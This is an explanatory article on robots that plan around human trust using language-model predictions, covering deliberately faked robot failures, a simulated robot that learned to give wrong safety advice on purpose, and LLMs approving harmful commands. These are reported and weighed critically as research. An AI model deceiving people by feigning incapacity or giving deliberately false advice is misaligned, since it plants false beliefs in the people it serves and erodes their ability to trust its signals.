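A hand-written rule might have done just as well. An engineer who knew that the robot would drop the knife could have programmed it to fumble the scissors every time, without modeling the person. That rule would also have kept the robot from going straight for the knife with the five people who fetched the whisk. Another option is to reorder the objects, as the 2018 robot did when it could not fail deliberately and went for the glass first. That would be riskier here, because a dropped knife ends the session and forfeits the points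 for the other utensils.

Zhang and Soh did not test either alternative or run the 2018 planner on this task. The study therefore shows that a planner with Davinci beat a plan that ignored trust, but not whether it would beat another planner that accounts for trust. Zhang and Soh call the results preliminary. They have published the code for both tasks and the answers to the utensil questionnaires, so other researchers could run new planners on the same problem.

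### Is it acceptable to fake a failure?

Someone who watches the robot fumble the scissors ends up with an accurate belief about the knife and a false one about the scissors. Soh raised this difficulty in 2020, three years before the utensil experiment, when he told NUS Computing that intentional failures can have downsides and "be viewed as deceptive", and need careful thought before anyone uses them. In a real kitchen, the downsides would also include physical risks, since the dirty end of a pair of scissors is presumably the blades.

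In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three forms of robot deception. A robot can deceive people about the outside world, pretend to have an inner state or ability that it lacks, or hide one that it has. Faked clumsiness fits the third form best, because the robot hides its ability to pass scissors. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people to judge one example of each form. Participants rated the hidden ability the most deceptive and approved of it the least, and they often blamed someone other than the robot.

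But the example of a hidden ability was a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest in a rented house, which is objectionable for reasons that don't apply to the scissors example. Participants generally approved of a different deception, in which a care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. People may therefore accept a deception that protects someone, as a faked failure is meant to, but no participant judged a robot that failed on purpose.

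Even well-meant deception could do harm once people know about it. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a study of the signals that vehicles display to pedestrians, participants who had been told the signals might be deceptive trusted them less, whether or not any deception took place. If people learned that robots sometimes fail on purpose, they might stop treating a failure as a warning, and the method would stop working.

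The 2018 robot's deception came from a planner that maximised reward using a model of how people respond, not from explicit programming. Other planners have produced similar results. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts buildings and advises a person whether to put on protective gear. In one version, the person tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends when they distrust it. If trust is at 0.2 and the robot expects danger, advising against the gear gives an 80% chance that the person will wear it. The robot learned to give the wrong advice deliberately. *ToP-ToM* (2023) reports similar reverse psychology in a robot trained to play a cheating game, when its policy did not account for trust.

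Guo and colleagues reduced the manipulation, with little loss of performance, by adding a bonus to the reward whenever the robot's action increased trust. The bonus shrank over time. It would be poorly suited to the knife case, though, because it would encourage the robot to pass the scissors well, and 14 of the 15 people who saw it do so went on to trust it with the knife.

The robot could instead warn the person that it might fail. Chen and colleagues point out that human teammates use language to set expectations, and they turned to deliberate failure because their robot arm could not speak. A spoken warning would lose no points and create no false beliefs. Some people might ignore it, since seeing a failure may be more convincing than hearing about one. But the warning wouldn't have to work as well as the fumbled scissors did. By the same arithmetic as before, a robot that passed the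 scissors properly and then warned that it might drop the knife would do better than one that deliberately fumbled the scissors, as long as fewer than 30% of people still let it try.

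## Do the findings hold for later models and real robots?

Davinci and T5 are long out of date, but the pattern in their scores may have persisted. Both models did fairly well when a prompt described named objects and events, and badly when the answer depended on distances. Later studies have tested parts of this pattern on newer models, though mostly with written scenes, videos and simulations rather than a robot in the same room as a person.

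### Tests with newer models

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, gave language models the questions from three earlier studies in which people had judged robots. In the first study, people watched 16 short videos of a robot, including one where it knocked a box off a table, and rated from 1 to 5 whether it should apologise, explain itself, ask for help and so on. The models got a written description of each video. The researchers compared the models' ratings with people's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people put the scenes in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

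GPT-4's average correlation with people was 0.82, compared with 0.54 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for the larger of two Llama 2 models. In the second study, where people had judged how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were, GPT-4's correlation was 0.83. The models can't have produced the first result by memorising answers, because the team ran them before publishing the human data.

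A rank correlation doesn't measure how high the ratings are, though. GPT-4 rated two options, saying what is happening and announcing the next action, about 1.8 points higher than people did. A robot that relied on those ratings could identify when an announcement is most useful but would still talk far too much.

No model did well on the third study, which measured how people's judgments change when a robot, rather than a human, performs an action. GPT-4's correlations with these changes were 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise, because it tended to give the robot and the human the same score. This is a problem for Zhang and Soh's original reasoning, because the stories and advice columns that a model learns from are mostly about people losing confidence in other people, and GPT-4 did not adjust well when the actor was a machine.

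Wachowiak and colleagues also replaced the written descriptions in the first study with video frames and dialogue. GPT-4's average correlation fell to 0.57, and it described only half of the videos correctly. In one video, a robot drove so close to people that they had to step out of its way, and the model failed to identify the problem. This resembles the personal-space failures of 2023, although the model may not have detected the movement because it received only one frame every three seconds.

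*GRACE* reused Zhang and Soh's prompting method on an extended version of MANNERS-DB, with three robots, 3,000 household scenes and nine actions. T5 had a root-mean-square error of 1.30 points on the five-point scale, and the much newer GPT-4o had an error of 1.37. GPT-4o's ratings correlated better with the human ratings, at 0.34 against T5's 0.25. A small neural network trained on the scenes beat both models, with an error of 1.21 and a correlation of 0.42. These errors are not comparable with the 2023 ones, because the extended dataset has only about three raters per scene and the original has about fifteen.

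The developers then added the reasons that raters had given for their scores, such as the robot being too close or the room too crowded. This lowered the error of a network that corrected GPT-4o's predictions from 1.21 to 1.09 and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.57. Some of this gain probably comes from hints in the reasons, since the raters wrote them to justify the scores that the network had to predict. A robot would have to ask someone for such reasons.

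GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old too, and current models may not share their trouble with spatial reasoning. Results from 2024 can't show whether a current model would recognise when a person finds a robot too close.

### What the person has seen

A robot that plans around someone's trust also has to keep track of what that person knows. If a woman was out of the room when the robot spilled her water, and never heard about it, the spill can't have lowered her trust. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether GPT-4 could take facts like this into account.

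They wrote 20 situations in which a person watches a robot and asked how the observer would interpret its behaviour. In one, the robot has to take a block to one of two places. It picks up the block and steps left, and the question is whether the observer would find this "legible", meaning it reveals where the robot is going. On the plain prompts, GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 people recruited online.

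The researchers then added a sentence to each prompt saying that the observer could not see the robot, and offered "can't say" as an answer. This was now always the right answer, but GPT-4 gave it in only 1 of the 20 cases. Irrelevant details, such as a label on the robot, also lowered its score.

Twenty more people saw a video of a real robot acting out the scene with the block, blurred to hide what the robot did. Three quarters chose "can't say". An image-capable version of GPT-4 received frames from the same video. It answered that it could not see the robot acting, but still got the main question wrong.

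Twenty situations and two models from 2023 are limited evidence for Verma and colleagues' conclusion that language models have no theory of mind. Another of their tests is also weak, because they repeated questions at the highest randomness setting, where answers are likely to change. The failure with the unseen robot is harder to dismiss, because the prompt plainly stated the decisive fact. Zhang and Soh's planning experiments could not have revealed this weakness, because the person always saw what the robot did.

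### Predicting one particular person

Language models have become popular as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some known human results, then rely on it where nobody has human data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why reproducing known results is not enough to justify this. The model must not have trained on the kind of scenario in the test, because that would inflate its score, and its errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare.

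The second condition is easy to overlook because a model's errors can cancel out on average and still distort comparisons. If a model overestimates people's trust by half a point after a robot fails and underestimates it by half a point after a success, it understates the difference between failure and success by a full point. Planners use such differences to choose actions, as when the robot chose to fumble the scissors. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate still distorted an estimated effect by about 30%.

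Zhang and Soh partly avoided this problem by testing their plan on real people. A company that relied on their results to use the same method for a new task would not have that check. Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses a sample of real answers to measure a model's bias and correct for it. Calibration can give sound averages for a population, but a home robot has to predict one person's behavior.

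Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how well language models do that, using four large datasets of survey and experiment answers. They divided each answer into four parts:

> answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency to answer high or low + the person's particular reaction to this question + noise

One dataset included people who had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, so the team could separate noise from stable differences. Stable reactions to particular questions accounted for 54.8% of the variance around the average answers, noise for 38.8%, and general tendencies for 6.4%.

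The language model recovered about a tenth of that last part. In all four datasets, a program that predicted the average of other people's answers came closer to individuals' answers than the language model did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Longer descriptions of the person helped only a little. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 explained 2.2% of the variance around the averages when given people's demographics, and 4.4% when given a full record of their earlier surveys. A person's own earlier answer to the same question was far more useful and recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific part.

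None of these questions concerned robots, but Soh's 2018 study suggests that trust works similarly, since people trusted the same robot differently with different tasks. A woman's age and personality may therefore be a poor guide to whether she trusts a robot with hot tea, and her own rating of that task last week would probably be much better. Zhang and Soh's trust prompts included this kind of rating, and Davinci predicted trust better than simply repeating that rating would. Their MANNERS-DB results are less relevant to individuals, because the models there had to predict the views of a group of raters.

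Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, report a result that looks more encouraging. They asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a model that always picked the more popular story could do this too. If 70% of people prefer the first story, that model would match a person's choice 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The result is promising for a robot interacting with someone for the first time, but it doesn't show that the model can predict how one person's choices differ from another's.

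Even group averages depend heavily on which model a developer uses. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of them also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline. The researchers gave three models a short description of each participant and the same information that participant had seen, then analysed the human and model ratings in the same way.

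| Who gave the ratings | Preference for headlines from one's own political side (points) | Effect of the AI verdict (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | about 0 | 0.168 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that the verdict accounts for, after setting aside variation due to other factors. GPT-5.2's results were close to people's on both measures. Llama showed no preference for headlines from its own side, and the verdict accounted for a far larger share of the variation in its ratings than in people's. The two smaller models ran on the researchers' own computers, which a robot maker might also want for speed or privacy. If a model overreacted to a robot's mistakes in the same way, a planner using it would greatly overestimate how much one fumbled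 handover changes people's minds, and might stage failures that serve no purpose.

### Planning with predictions

Zhang and Soh found that predictions from a language model could improve a robot's plan. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, found the opposite in a different set-up. Separate copies of a language model controlled a simulated robot and a simulated human as they did 1,000 household tasks together. The two could not discuss their plans. In half of the settings, each had to predict the other's next action before choosing its own. Predicting lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points.

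Even the best of the four models correctly predicted the type of its partner's next action, such as picking something up, only about a third of the time. The researchers suspect that an agent sometimes left a job undone because it predicted that its partner would do it. They did not test this directly, and the instruction to predict also made the prompts longer, which may have caused some of the harm. Their explanation does fit the results for DeepSeek V3.2, whose loss shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4 as it received more information and predicted better. Simply letting the agents see what their partner was doing reduced unnecessary work for every model.

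The agents in the 2026 study each made a single guess and then chose an action. Zhang and Soh's planner instead weighs every possible response by its probability, so an unlikely response with serious consequences still affects its choice. The study is therefore good evidence against acting on single guesses, but weaker evidence against planning with probabilities. Its "human" was also a language model, and people may be easier or harder to predict.

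In *HINT-Plan*, Liu, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) built a system close to what Zhang and Soh had proposed, with separate parts for understanding the person and planning the robot's steps. A vision-language model infers a person's goal, such as putting away two books, from camera images of them at home. It also receives a scene graph, which records which room each object is in and what it is resting on. Software translates the goals into a formal planning language. A conventional planner then finds steps for the robot and the person that let each reach their goal without both needing the same object at the same time.

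In 2,400 simulated trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, this worked 69.7% of the time, compared with 35.5% when the same model wrote the plans itself. The success rate was 97.9% when the model had inferred the person's goal correctly and 20.6% when it had not. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts a plan as a success only if it achieves the person's true goal. But when the researchers gave the planner the true goals, the success rate rose to 96.4%, so most failures came from misjudging the person's goal.

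The system did much worse on longer activities. It succeeded in 99.1% of trials when the person had only one step left, but in 25.5% when the person had moved one object and the model had to predict that a second would follow, and which one.

HINT-Plan assumes that the person cooperates and will follow some sensible route to the goal. It has no model of trust, so it could not predict that someone would stop the robot from touching a wine glass. It is also slow for use around people. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 6.4 seconds to respond, and someone could reach for a cup of tea in that time.

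### Models that choose the robot's actions

In Zhang and Soh's system, the language model only predicts people. A bad prediction can make the planner choose badly from the designers' list of actions, but it can't add a dangerous new action. In other systems, including the one Szlatincsán and colleagues tested, the language model chooses what the robot does, so its judgment about what is acceptable directly affects the robot's actions.

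Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) examined this risk in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They found that language models approved harmful commands for robots, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. They also found discrimination, such as models labelling people described as "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied".

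Approving a harmful command is a danger mainly when the model chooses the actions, but discrimination can also be a problem when the model only makes predictions. If a prompt mentions someone's disability or nationality, a biased prediction could lead the planner to offer that person less help, or to fail on purpose more often in front of them. The 2023 paper did not test for this. Less obvious errors could have similar effects. Hullman and colleagues report that models may predict some groups less accurately, including older people, who are among the most likely users of robots that help at home.

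### Soh's work since 2023

Soh has since used language models in a role where their mistakes are easier to catch. In the SocRATES project, he and his colleagues use them to write social scenarios for testing robots that move around people. Engineers can read a scenario and discard it if it is unrealistic, but when a robot in someone's kitchen relies on a wrong prediction, the mistake may not become apparent until the person reacts.

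Soh also returned to the larger idea behind the 2023 paper in his keynote at ICRA 2025, a major robotics conference, titled "A Foundation Model for HRI?" A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In January 2026 he said that robots struggle with both physical and social intelligence.
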